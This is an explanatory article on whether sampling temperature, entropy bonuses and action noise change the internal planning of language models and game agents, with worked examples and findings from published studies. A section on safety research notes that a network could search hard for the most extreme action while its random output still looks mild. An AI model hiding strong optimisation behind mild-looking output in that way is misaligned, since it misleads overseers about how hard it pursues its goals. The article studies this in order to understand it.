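# Does randomness at the output constrain planning inside a neural network?

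## What do output randomness, internal planning and mildness mean?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A neural network scores every possible next token, and a separate routine then picks one, usually by a random draw that favours higher scores. Many game-playing programs pick their moves in the same way. Some of these networks also plan, meaning they work out something about a later word or move and use it to choose the next one. It is an open question how far the randomness and the planning affect each other. A random draw at the output, or training that rewards randomness, could change the planning inside the network, or it could change only which option comes out.

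### From context to next word

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, shows how a model continues the context "So long and thanks for". The network converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations, and any planning that does not appear in the written text has to happen there. The network then produces a logit, or raw score, for each token in the vocabulary. In the textbook's example, cut down to four words, "all" has a logit of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, which gives 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. A sampler draws one word at random with those probabilities. If it draws "all", the program adds "all" to the context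 and runs the network again on the longer text.

The sampler draws a word after the network has finished its computation for that step, so the draw cannot alter that computation. But the drawn word becomes part of the input to every later step, just like the words the user typed. In a game, the draw changes the board instead of the text. A rule that gives each action a probability in each situation is called a stochastic policy.

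The alternative is greedy choice, which always takes the option with the highest logit. Jurafsky and Martin report that greedy choice makes for generic and repetitive text. Plain sampling has the opposite fault. Each odd word is improbable, but there are so many of them that together they turn up often enough to spoil sentences. The most common remedy is temperature, a number T by which the program divides the logits before the softmax:

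pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of option i and pᵢ its probability. For three options with logits 2, 1 and 0 the formula gives:

| Temperature | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

(Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.) The ranking is the same in every row, but the gaps change. The best option is about 7.4 times as likely as the runner-up at temperature 0.5, and about 1.6 times as likely at temperature 2. As T approaches zero, the best option's probability approaches 1. Division by zero is undefined, so software usually treats a setting of zero as greedy choice, as Mistral's developer documentation page *Temperature* explains.

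A network that is still in training can learn to cancel the effect of temperature. If it learns to output logits of 4, 2 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0, then sampling at a temperature of 2 gives the same probabilities as the original logits at a temperature of 1, which are 67%, 24% and 9%. Fixed action noise is randomness that the network cannot cancel this way, such as a rule that replaces one move in ten with a move chosen at random.

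### Training on given text and on the model's own draws

Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from very large amounts of existing text, needs no sampler. At each position the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training program computes a loss of −log p, where p is the probability given to the token that really follows. With the probabilities in the table, the loss is 0.41 if the true token was given 67% and 2.41 if it was given 9%. The program then adds the true token to the context, whatever the network predicted, and moves to the next position. This method is called teacher forcing, and under it the network never has to continue from a bad token of its own.

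*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert) describes how reinforcement learning trains a language model. The model writes whole answers to a set of prompts, drawing its tokens at random. A reward model, a second network that rates answers, scores each one. An update to the weights then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. If the model draws an unlucky word in the first sentence, that word stays, and the score depends on how well the model continues from it.

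Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest that teacher forcing lowers the pressure to plan, because the text supplies the right word even when the network has failed to prepare for it. The pressure may be higher when a model has to deal with the results of its own poor planning. They offer this as a possible explanation for how little planning they found in mid-sized models, but did not test it.

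Two additions to the training objective act directly on the output distribution. An entropy bonus rewards the network for keeping the distribution spread out. Entropy is the average of −log p over the options, weighted by their probabilities p. It is zero when one option is certain and largest when all are equally likely. For the three rows of the table it is 0.44, 0.83 and 1.02, and the maximum for three options is 1.10. The training program multiplies the entropy by a small weight and adds it to the objective. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used an entropy term with a weight of 0.01 to train an agent to play the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent drew its moves at random from the output distribution during training and took the most probable move afterwards.

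A KL penalty charges the model for moving away from a reference model, typically a frozen copy of itself from before reinforcement learning. The usual form, in Lambert's *Lecture 10*, is

reward = score − λ · KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where λ sets the strength and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log p(trained) − log p(reference) over draws from the trained model. If the reference has the probabilities 67%, 24% and 9% and training has sharpened them to 87%, 12% and 2%, the divergence is about 0.12. If nothing has moved, it is zero.

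A KL penalty and an entropy bonus can both keep a model from putting all its probability on one answer, but they differ where the reference model is nearly certain of the next word. There the KL penalty favours keeping that certainty, while the entropy bonus still favours spreading probability across other words. The KL penalty has become less common. According to Lambert, several 2026 recipes for models that use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave it out.

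### What counts as planning inside a network

Experiments on networks need a stricter standard for what counts as a plan than everyday speech, where the word can mean anything from a vague intention to a worked-out sequence of chess moves. The two most useful standards here come from research on language and on games.

Hanna and Ameisen count a language model as planning for a word only if it has an internal representation of that word that causes the model both to write the word at some later position (forward planning) and to write a lead-up that suits the word (backward planning). Their standard example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. If a representation of "accountant" is already active and pushes the model towards "an", both conditions hold. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation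 of Austin may well be active as soon as the model has processed "Texas", and deleting it may stop the model from writing "Austin". But "is" would have come next for any city, so the lead-up doesn't depend on Austin. This is forward planning without backward planning, so it doesn't meet their definition.

Earlier work often used a weaker test for planning. Researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input, to predict a word the model would write later, and some took accurate predictions as evidence of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could predict the future output of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no planning. Probes can also detect information that the network contains but does not use.

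They tested this by giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. From the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe could often predict which of four common animals would appear. On Llama-3 8B it reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer (F1 is an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1), though it did noticeably worse on several other models. They then replaced the last-token activations in all layers at once with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If those activations held the plan, the other animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than one case in ten, and in most cases the animal did not change.

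That result is strong evidence that a successful probe doesn't prove there is a plan. It is weaker evidence that no plan existed, because the paste replaced the activations at only one position and the model could still draw on the rest of the original prompt. Hanna and Ameisen also allow that several features might determine the animal, in which case an intervention would have to change all of them.

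Bush and colleagues define planning for a different kind of system, an agent that plays Sokoban. In this grid game, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can never pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game responds to moves. Older definitions of planning in reinforcement learning require such a model, but Bush and colleagues require only the abilities it is supposed to provide. The agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does.

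Their test has a step for each requirement. First, they train probes to detect facts that a planner would need, such as which direction a box will next leave a given square. They then watch how the decoded plan develops as the network computes, looking for signs such as a workable route replacing a blocked one. Finally, they intervene causally by changing the activations to write a different route into the plan, and check whether the agent takes it.

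Both standards rightly require evidence of causation, but only Bush and colleagues also require the network to evaluate alternatives. A language model that built a line towards the first rhyme to become active, without weighing it against any other, could meet Hanna and Ameisen's standard but not theirs. Evaluation is the more important requirement for the question of randomness, because the worry about powerful systems concerns how hard they search among alternatives, and a network can represent a goal without searching much. Neither standard measures how much planning occurs, however, and "less planning" could mean looking fewer steps ahead, considering fewer alternatives, or comparing them more crudely.

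### Why safety researchers ask

Interest in this question comes from work on mildness, which means pursuing a goal well enough without pushing towards the most extreme way of achieving it. In the example from the Alignment Forum's *soft optimizer* entry, a mild system told to paint one car pink paints one car and stops, while a system that maximises may go to absurd lengths to raise the probability that at least one car is pink from 0.999 to 0.9999. Taylor et al. (2016) describe the aim as plans that are clever enough but not "maximally clever". Choosing at random among good actions could help, since the draw will seldom land on the single most extreme option, and proposals such as the quantilizer (a rule that draws at random from the best fraction of the actions a trusted source might take) use this idea. But something has to find and rank the good actions before the draw. A network may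 search as hard as it can for the best action, give that action and a few close rivals high logits, and leave only the final draw to a sampler. The Alignment Forum entry makes a similar point about reasoning in general: at many steps, taking the top-ranked solution is just as easy as taking a random high-ranking one. So if the randomness enters only at the output, an output that looks mild is weak evidence that the network's internal planning is mild.

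### What randomness could do to the planning

Raising the temperature of a network that plans, or training it with noise, can make its choices more random. Its internal computation may stay the same. In that case, the network forms the same plan, compares the same alternatives and computes the same logits from any given context, and only the final sampling differs.

Another possibility is that the network plans just as much but arrives at a different plan. In Sokoban, a box pushed against a wall can never be moved away from it, so pushing a box close to a wall is risky for an agent whose moves sometimes go wrong. A longer route across open floor leaves room to recover. An agent trained with noisy moves might learn to prefer the longer route, and finding it could take more computation than finding the short one, because the agent has to account for its own errors. The agent would then look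 more careful without searching any less.

The remaining possibility is that the network plans less. Each further step gives a randomly sampled action another chance to disrupt the plan, so working out distant steps may add too little reward for training to sustain it. The network would then plan less far ahead, consider fewer alternatives, or let the plan have less influence on the next action. A mild output reflects milder computation only in this case. Mixtures are also possible, such as an agent that looks fewer moves ahead but checks each move for more ways it could go wrong.

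Behaviour alone will rarely show which of these has happened. An agent that takes the long way round may have planned around its own errors, or it may have failed to find the short way. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to measure planning inside networks whose outputs differ in randomness. Hanna and Ameisen developed methods for measuring planning, as did Bush and colleagues, but neither group varied the randomness, so their findings are only indirect evidence on the question.

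## Does it matter whether the randomness is added after training or during it?

It matters because a network can adapt only to randomness present during training. Raising the temperature after training doesn't change the weights. Training at a higher temperature does, but the network may learn to cancel the added randomness by producing larger logits, and otherwise plan as before. If larger logits can't remove the noise, as with a joystick that sometimes sticks, training gives the network an incentive to plan for its own mistakes.

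### Raising the temperature of a finished model

Suppose a trained model has written the first line of a couplet and is about to start the second. The model samples each token after computing its activations, so any plan for the rhyme in those activations is the same at a temperature of 0.1 as at a temperature of 2. A probe would give the same reading at both temperatures, and a causal intervention would change the logits by the same amount.

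All the possible continuations of a prompt form a branching tree. In a trained model, the activations at each branching point are fixed, and temperature affects only how often a run reaches that point. Nearly all runs follow the same few branches at low temperatures, but as the temperature rises, more of them reach branches with unlikely words, and the network then has to continue from an unusual context. Temperature can affect a trained model's later planning only by changing the context in this way.

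The odd words that sampling produces seem to do little harm up to a temperature of about 1. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze (2024) gave multiple-choice problems to nine models and found no statistically significant change in performance between temperatures of 0 and 1. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared the same two temperatures on 1,094 questions with four recent open models, and the rate of complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point in each. Recalling facts may need little planning, so mathematics is a better test. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a reasoning model solved 49 of 156 mathematical tasks at temperature 0, 50 at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 at 1. The paper attributes the drop at temperature 1 to incoherent reasoning,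 but a difference of four tasks could easily be chance.

Some models fail badly at temperatures above 1. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models on school mathematics and on harder multiple-choice questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the harder questions, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six models lost points because they more often failed to answer at all, not because they gave more wrong answers. Typically they ran on until they hit the length limit, and in the sample of Llama-3.1 outputs that La Rosa checked, all the text cut off at temperature 1.3 was gibberish. The losses therefore may not mean that the models could no longer plan their way through a problem.

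La Rosa then added truncation, a filter that discards the least probable tokens before the draw. On each model and task, the best filter restored accuracy to within six points of its level at temperature 0.7. Truncation doesn't change the network, so the logits must already have contained the information needed to solve the problems. This result probably overstates the recovery somewhat, because La Rosa picked the best filter after seeing the results and used only 50 questions per task.

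Averages can also hide large effects on single questions. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. In the first, greedy choice solves the question, and the chance of success falls as temperature rises. In the second, greedy choice fails, and the chance of success rises from zero to a peak before it falls. Many questions in the second group need only a little randomness to be solved. Because the network is the same at every temperature, it solves them by sampling a branch that greedy choice never takes, not by planning better.

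Games show the same thing with larger numbers. Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, trained 40 agents on eight Atari games, five agents per game, with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then froze the networks and let each agent play 100 episodes under each of 11 rules for turning logits into moves. Average scores in three of the games were:

| Game | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 10 |
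|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 154 | 242 | 205 | 96 | 5 |
| Q*bert | 3,894 | 3,440 | 2,405 | 844 | 312 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 14.6 | −19.1 |

Greedy play did best in three of the eight games, and some randomness helped in the other five. Jang and colleagues suggest that a little randomness breaks an agent out of repetitive loops. The scores in each row come from the same networks, so a fifty-fold difference in Breakout doesn't measure how well those networks plan from a given screen.

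Jang and colleagues also examined the agents' value estimates, which predict the score still to come. Results were often worse than predicted after actions to which the agent gave a low probability, and they conclude that the estimates had overfitted to the agent's usual moves. This doesn't follow, because a value estimate averages over everything the agent might do next, and an action usually has a low probability because it is worse than the others. Even perfect estimates would look too high after such an action.

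A simpler problem with raising the temperature after training is that these agents see only the last four frames of the game, so they have almost no way to detect the change. An agent that learned to play with one rate of slips will keep choosing routes that suit that rate, even when it slips three times as often.

A language model has a better chance of detecting added randomness, because its own odd words stay in the context. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, studied how a model's own text affects signs of planning. They asked two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, for 60 guesses in a row at the heights of random British adults, and repeated this from 69 starting heights. They then fitted a regression that used the activations at each comma to predict the third guess ahead, eight tokens later. As the models'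 own guesses built up, the share of variation explained rose to nearly 0.8 in one model and close to 1 in the other. Yan and colleagues think that a human-written prompt is slightly unfamiliar to a model, and that the model's plan becomes more stable as its own text fills the context.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Yan and colleagues used greedy choice throughout this experiment, and a greedy model that lists numbers may fall into a repeating pattern. The third guess ahead is then easy to predict even if the model has no plan. Hanna and Ameisen raise the same objection about models that write 0, 2, 4, 6. Yan and colleagues also did not alter the activations to see whether the later guesses changed.

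In Yan and colleagues' second experiment, the models continued a list of 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve, and then a list of 64 numbers they had written themselves. When the curve's mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the drawn list and 9.4 after its own. Qwen showed no significant difference for any of the seven means. So a model's own text can change what it does next, at least in some models. If the explanation is right, a high temperature should slow the settling, because it fills the context with words to which the model assigns low probability. Yan and colleagues did not test this.

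### Training at a higher temperature

When the sampler runs at a high temperature during training, the network can cancel the effect by learning larger logits. In a typical language model, the final layer computes the logits by multiplying the last activations by a grid of weights. If those weights are multiplied by the temperature, the network produces the same probabilities that the original weights would give at a temperature of 1. The earlier layers, where any planning takes place, don't need to change.

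Training will push the network towards this solution wherever mistakes are costly. Suppose that one of two moves wins and the other loses. If the winning move's logit is higher by d, the chance of drawing the losing move is

1 / (1 + exp(d / T))

To keep the chance of drawing the worse of two moves at 1%, the network needs a logit gap of 4.6 at a temperature of 1 and 9.2 at a temperature of 2. If the moves are equally good, separating them doesn't increase the reward. A network that trains with random draws therefore benefits from learning which positions make a bad draw harmful, so that it can separate the logits there and leave its other choices random. That could take more foresight than greedy play, since the network has to evaluate the runner-up moves as well as the best one.

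Jang and colleagues' agents seem to have done something like this. They all trained with the same algorithm settings, including a small entropy bonus, but ended up with very different amounts of randomness. At a temperature of 1, the average entropy of their choices was 0.04 out of a possible 1.10 in Freeway, 1.58 out of 2.89 in Alien, and 1.13 out of 1.79 in Pong. The Pong agents still won almost every rally despite this much randomness, partly because several of the game's six actions move the paddle in the same way, so it makes no difference which of them the sampler draws.

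Some evidence suggests that training also affects how much a language model's performance drops at higher temperatures. La Rosa compared Llama-3.1-8B with Hermes-3-8B, which started from the same pretrained model but were trained differently afterward. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, Llama's score on the harder questions fell by 38 points and Hermes's fell by 19. La Rosa does not identify the cause of the difference. Either larger gaps between the logits at critical words or a different style of answer could explain it.

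A network cannot always cancel the temperature by making its logits larger. Many training programs slightly penalize large weights, which discourages large logits, and some designs cap the logits. Dividing the logits by a higher temperature T also shrinks the gradient that reaches each logit, so a short training run may end before the logits have grown enough. An entropy bonus acts on the probabilities after the division, so larger logits don't remove its effect.

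If the network does cancel the temperature, changing the temperature later may have an effect the developer didn't expect. The network that learned to output logits of 4, 2 and 0 because it trained at a temperature of 2 gives its best option a probability of 87% at a temperature of 1. A network that trained at 1 and learned logits of 2, 1 and 0 gives it 67%. A developer who trained at a high temperature to make the model's choices more random, and then released it at the usual setting, would have made them less random.

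### Noise that larger logits cannot remove

Fixed action noise is different, because the network can't turn it off by being more certain. The classic example is a small grid with a cliff, from the *Q-learning* section of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. An agent has to get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the squares between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge. On 10% of its moves, the agent goes in a random direction regardless of its preference.

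A random move is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling on each square beside the cliff. There are ten such squares, so its chance of falling on each attempt is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. On average, it falls 0.29 times before it gets across and loses about 29 points, plus the steps it has to repeat. A detour along the top of the grid adds only four steps, so it is clearly better for an agent that moves at random this often.

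Whether the agent learns this depends on how its training treats the slips. Sutton and Barto compare two methods that both keep a table of values, one for each action on each square, and update the table after every step. SARSA updates the value of an action towards

reward + Q(next square, action actually taken there)

and Q-learning updates it towards

reward + the largest Q(next square, any action)

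where Q is the current value in the table. With SARSA, the random moves feed into the values. About once in 40 visits to a square beside the cliff, the action actually taken there is a fatal one, and this takes at least 2.5 points off the value of walking onto that square. Ten such squares cost far more than the four extra steps, so SARSA learns the detour. Q-learning assumes that the next move will be the best one available, so it learns values for an agent that never slips. It learns the route along the edge, and keeps falling off.

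Both agents make random moves equally often. Q-learning learns the route that would be best without them, but it scores worse than SARSA during training. If the share of random moves gradually falls to zero, both methods end up learning the route along the cliff's edge.

The amount of noise also matters. In another grid problem, from the section *On-Policy Learning* of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, going up from the starting square leads towards a dangerous area and going right avoids it. With 10% random moves, SARSA assigns a value of 13.95 to going up and 13.04 to going right, so the agent goes up. With 20%, the values are 7.90 and 9.27, so it goes right. Q-learning assigns 23.28 to going up and 19.48 to going right, however often the agent explores.

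The source of the noise also matters. In the cliff example, the random moves come from the agent's own exploration, and Q-learning can leave them out by assuming the best next move. If gusts of wind pushed the agent with the same probabilities, the falls would be part of how the world responds to each action, so Q-learning would count them and learn the detour too.

Reinforcement learning on a language model's own samples resembles SARSA, because the reward depends on the words actually sampled. This gives the model an incentive to avoid sentences that one unlucky word could ruin. But unlike the agent in the cliff-walking example, the model can also learn to widen the gap between the logits of good and bad words where a bad word would ruin the sentence, which lets it use such sentences safely.

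SARSA and Q-learning both choose moves by looking up the best action in a table, without looking ahead. The cliff example therefore shows which route suits a noisy agent, but not how much internal planning a network would need to find that route.

### What a sticking joystick does to memorised play

Atari games offer a larger test, because the original console had no source of randomness. The same moves always lead to the same result, so an agent can score well by memorising a long sequence of moves and repeating it without looking at the screen. Researchers call this open-loop play, and they call play that responds to what happens closed-loop.

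*The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) tested agents that had memorised their moves by replacing a small share of those moves with random ones. Performance fell drastically even at a rate of 0.5%, though at that rate an agent has only a 37% chance of getting through 200 frames, a little over three seconds of play, without a random move. Agents trained with the same 0.5% of random moves scored lower in a game without noise but coped much better with noise.

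*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2018) proposed a standard form of noise for these games, called sticky actions. At every frame, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of the new one. Machado and colleagues tested this on an algorithm they call the Brute and compared it with DQN, a neural network that learns to value each action from the screen. The Brute stores every sequence of moves and screens it has tried, works back from the results to value each branch, and follows the best branch so far.

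In the game Asterix, the Brute scored 6,909 without sticky actions and 308 with them, while DQN went from 3,501 to 3,123. In Space Invaders, the Brute fell from 1,432 to 148, while DQN stayed about level, going from 673 to 687. In the sticky-action runs, both algorithms trained and played with the noise, so the Brute had the chance to adapt. It failed because it treats every history as a separate situation, and when the joystick sticks at unpredictable moments, the same history rarely occurs twice.

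The Brute is the more obvious planner of the two, since it searches a tree of long sequences and picks the best. But these results aren't clear evidence that noise defeats planning, because the Brute also treats two histories as different even when they lead to the same position. A planner that started afresh from the current screen would not have that weakness. DQN's steady score doesn't show that it plans, since it may just react well.

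The form of the noise also matters. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the side. If a random action replaces the chosen one near the edge, the jump may be fatal at once. With sticky actions, Machado and colleagues point out, an agent can let go of the joystick before it lands on the edge, and the old action will probably have stopped repeating by the time it could be fatal. Looking a little way ahead therefore helps an agent protect itself against this noise.

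Sticky actions are still on by default in the Atari software, at the same 25%. Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* explains that this was the highest setting at which human testers could not feel any lag. Many later Atari agents will therefore have learned under a fixed level of action noise, which may have helped or hindered any planning that developed inside them.

### Why noise can make it better to wait

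Noise can also change when an agent should commit to a goal. In *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005), the physicist Hilbert Kappen gives the example of a drunken spider that can get home by crossing a lake on a narrow bridge or by walking round it. The spider should take the bridge when sober, but when drunk it sways at random and should go round, just as the noisy agent should keep away from the cliff. While the lake is still far off, the drunken spider has no reason to choose a route, because its swaying may carry it to one side anyway and any effort to steer could be wasted.

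Kappen works this out exactly for a simpler case in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005). A particle drifts towards a wall with two narrow gaps, at positions +1 and −1. Random noise of strength ν pushes it sideways. It can steer, but steering costs effort. With the particle at position x and a time τ left before the wall, the best steering is

u = (tanh(x / ντ) − x) / τ

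where tanh is a smooth function that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through zero when x is zero. Without noise, tanh becomes exactly 1 or −1, and the particle heads for the nearer gap from the start.

When the particle is at 0.5, halfway between the middle and the upper gap, and has 2 units of time left, it should steer towards the gap at a rate of 0.25 if there is no noise. With a noise strength of 1, it should instead steer back towards the middle at a rate of 0.13. With the same noise but only half a unit of time left, it should steer towards the gap at 0.52. Near the middle, a particle with noise strength ν should switch to steering towards a gap when the time left, τ, falls below 1/ν, so doubling the noise strength halves the time left at the switch.

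The noisy particle's steering takes both gaps into account the whole time, though an observer might think it has no plan until shortly before the wall. Calculating the best steering is also harder with noise. Kappen notes that efficient methods exist for the noiseless problem, while the general noisy problem becomes intractable as the number of dimensions grows. His own method avoids this for a special class of problems by averaging over many possible paths, giving more weight to paths with lower penalties, much as the soft value does for a random policy.

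This matters when researchers look for plans inside a network. A probe for an agent's chosen goal could succeed early on if the agent trained without noise, but only late if it trained with noise. The early failure could equally mean that the agent trained with noise plans less or that it is keeping two goals open, and a researcher would need to probe for both goals to find out. However, Kappen's result is about the best possible controller, and a trained network may not come close to it.

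People's movements seem to follow the same logic. Harris and Wolpert proposed in 1998 that the brain plans a reach to keep its endpoint as consistent as possible, given that stronger muscle commands produce more noise. *Optimal Compensation for Temporal Uncertainty in Movement Planning* explains that without this noise, the quickest movement would be full acceleration followed by full braking, but people do not move like that. People also allow for their own inaccuracy when they aim. In experiments described in *Human decision making anticipates future performance in motor learning*, people pointed quickly at a target that partly overlapped a penalty area. They shifted their aim away from the penalty area, sometimes far from the centre of the target, and came close to the best possible score. In both cases the noise changes the plan, which requires the planner to know something about its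 own errors.

### Does noise defeat long plans?

The best argument that noise should reduce planning is that errors accumulate. If each step has a 5% chance of going wrong, a fixed plan of 20 steps goes without error only 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). For a plan of 60 steps, the figure is 5%, so working out step 60 in advance seems pointless.

But this calculation assumes that the agent has to follow the plan blindly. Suppose instead that it checks its position and replans after each step, and that a slip only wastes one step. It then needs about 21 steps on average instead of 20. If it has 25 steps available, it succeeds 99.9% of the time. The agent rarely follows the original plan in detail, but it still gains from having looked 20 steps ahead, because that is how it knew which way to go.

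Noise makes looking ahead more valuable when a slip does permanent damage, as a careless push can in Sokoban, because planning again afterwards won't help. An agent with a 5% chance of slipping at each step has a 36% chance of completing a 20-step route where any slip is fatal, but a 77% chance of completing a 24-step route where a slip is fatal at only five steps. To choose between them before it sets out, the agent must look ahead along both routes and check what a slip would do at each step.

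Noise makes distant steps less important when a slip wipes out the effects of everything the agent has done. Suppose every step has a 5% chance of ending the game, whatever the agent does. A reward 20 steps away then counts for 36% of its full value, and one 60 steps away counts for 5%. This is the same arithmetic as a discount rate, which training programs often use to make later rewards count for less. An agent in such a game would gain little from planning far ahead, so training would only weakly encourage it.

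Even then, a network might not plan less. Most networks run the same layers at every step whether they plan or not, so planning less saves no computation. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the network to drop planning that has become less useful. The network would plan less only if planning never developed or if training replaced it with something that improved the score more.

None of the experiments with noise described here measured planning inside a network, so only this reasoning supports the claim that noise reduces planning. The case that noise changes planning is much stronger. Fixed noise changes which route is best and when to commit to it, and even a simple learner such as SARSA learns the safer route. Temperature during training can have similar effects, but only to the extent that something stops the network from cancelling it. Changing the temperature after training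 cannot alter a plan until an unusual word or move has changed the situation the network is planning from.

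## Does a random policy need less foresight than a greedy one?

The best possible random policy needs no less foresight than a greedy one. A greedy planner only has to find the best future, while a policy rewarded for randomness must account for how good all its futures are and how many there are. A random policy that is good but not optimal can work with much less search.

### The soft Bellman equation

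Start with a single choice. Option i brings a reward rᵢ, and the policy picks it with probability pᵢ. With an entropy bonus of weight T, training maximises

Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ − T Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The first part is the average reward, and the second adds T times the entropy. The best probabilities are a softmax of the rewards at temperature T:

pᵢ* = exp(rᵢ / T) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / T)

To check this, take logarithms, which gives rᵢ = T log pᵢ* + T log Z. Putting that in place of rᵢ turns the objective into

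T log Z − T · KL(p ‖ p*)

The KL divergence is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the best policy. The best achievable total, T log Z, is the soft value of the situation.

Most choices lead to further choices. An action a in situation s then brings its immediate reward plus the soft value of the next situation, s′, and this sum takes the place of the reward in the calculation above:

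Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = T log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a) / T)

These lines make up the soft Bellman equation. The best policy uses the Q values as logits and samples an action from their softmax at temperature T. Only the differences between the logits affect the policy. The ordinary Bellman equation, which Q-learning uses, has the largest Q value instead of the log-sum-exp in the second line.

The equation can be solved backwards from the end of the text or game. If each action has a certain result, as adding a word to a text does, repeated substitution gives

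V(s) = T log Σ exp(total reward / T)

where the sum runs over every possible continuation from s. Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018), in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization*, derived this form for text because they wanted to turn a score for a whole sentence into a target for each word.

### A choice between two futures

An agent chooses A or B and then makes a second choice that ends the game. After A, the second choice brings a reward of 3 or 0. After B, it brings 2 either way. A greedy planner takes A, because 3 is the highest reward available.

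At a temperature of 1, the soft value after A is log(e³ + e⁰), or 3.05, and after B it is log(e² + e²), or 2.69. The softmax of these two numbers gives A a probability of 59%. At a temperature of 3, the soft values are 3.94 and 4.08, and the probability of A falls to 49%. B becomes more likely than A above a temperature of about 2.08.

B wins at high temperatures because its two continuations are equally good, so the agent can choose between them completely at random and collect the largest possible entropy bonus. A's risk isn't the reason. At a temperature of 3, the agent still picks the 3 over the 0 about 73% of the time, so A brings 2.19 on average and B only 2. Risk would make B better under fixed action noise. For example, if a coin flip made the second choice, A would bring 1.5 on average, less than B's 2.

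The next table gives the probability of A for three sets of logits, each sampled at two temperatures.

| How the network computes its logits | Sampled at T = 1 | Sampled at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best future only (3 and 2) | 73% | 58% |
| Soft values for T = 1 (3.05 and 2.69) | 59% | 53% |
| Soft values for T = 3 (3.94 and 4.08) | 47% | 49% |

Sampling at a higher temperature moves each row towards 50% but never across it. B can become the more likely choice only if the logits change, and that change would remain even without sampling. If a developer switched the third network to greedy choice, it would take B every time and get 2. A weak entropy bonus does almost nothing to favour B. With the weight of 0.01 that Bush and colleagues used for their Sokoban agent, the soft values in this example would be 3.00 and 2.01.

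The greedy planner also needs less information. Once it has found the 3 and established that nothing after B is worth more, it can stop searching. The soft planner must also find the 0 and count the continuations of B. If B had only one continuation, still worth 2, the soft-optimal policy at a temperature of 1 would take A 74% of the time instead of 59%.

### Next-word models and whole-response models

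*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) applies the soft Bellman equation to language models. An energy-based model gives a single score to each complete response, and a response's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of those exponentials over all possible responses. The score covers the beginning and end of a response together, whereas a next-word model has to fix the beginning before it generates the rest.

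Blondel and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model nevertheless correspond one to one at a temperature of 1. When the whole-response score is a sum of rewards for individual words, adding the soft value of what follows to each word's reward gives the logits of a next-word model with exactly the same distribution over responses. Subtracting the soft values recovers the rewards. The proof uses only the chain rule of probability. In the example above, the four complete games have probabilities of 56%, 3%, 21% and 21% at a temperature of 1. The first two begin with A, and their probabilities add up to the 59% probability of starting with A.

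Converting a next-word model into a whole-response model takes little computation, because the work grows in proportion to the length of the response. The opposite conversion requires summing over every possible response, and there are about 10⁹⁴ of these for 20-token responses with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

Training on text avoids that sum. Blondel and colleagues prove that the lowest possible next-word loss equals the lowest possible loss for a whole-response model, so a perfectly trained next-word model has the right soft values built into its logits. Teacher forcing therefore doesn't, in principle, prevent a model from learning these values. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing lowers the pressure to plan. They could still be right, because their suggestion concerns what networks learn on the way to that minimum, and real networks never quite reach it.

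The exact correspondence holds for unrestricted functions, in effect a table with a separate entry for every possible context. A real network has to compress that table into its weights. For this case, Blondel and colleagues bound the KL divergence between the network's distribution over responses and the ideal one by

2 × (maximum response length) × (largest error in any logit)

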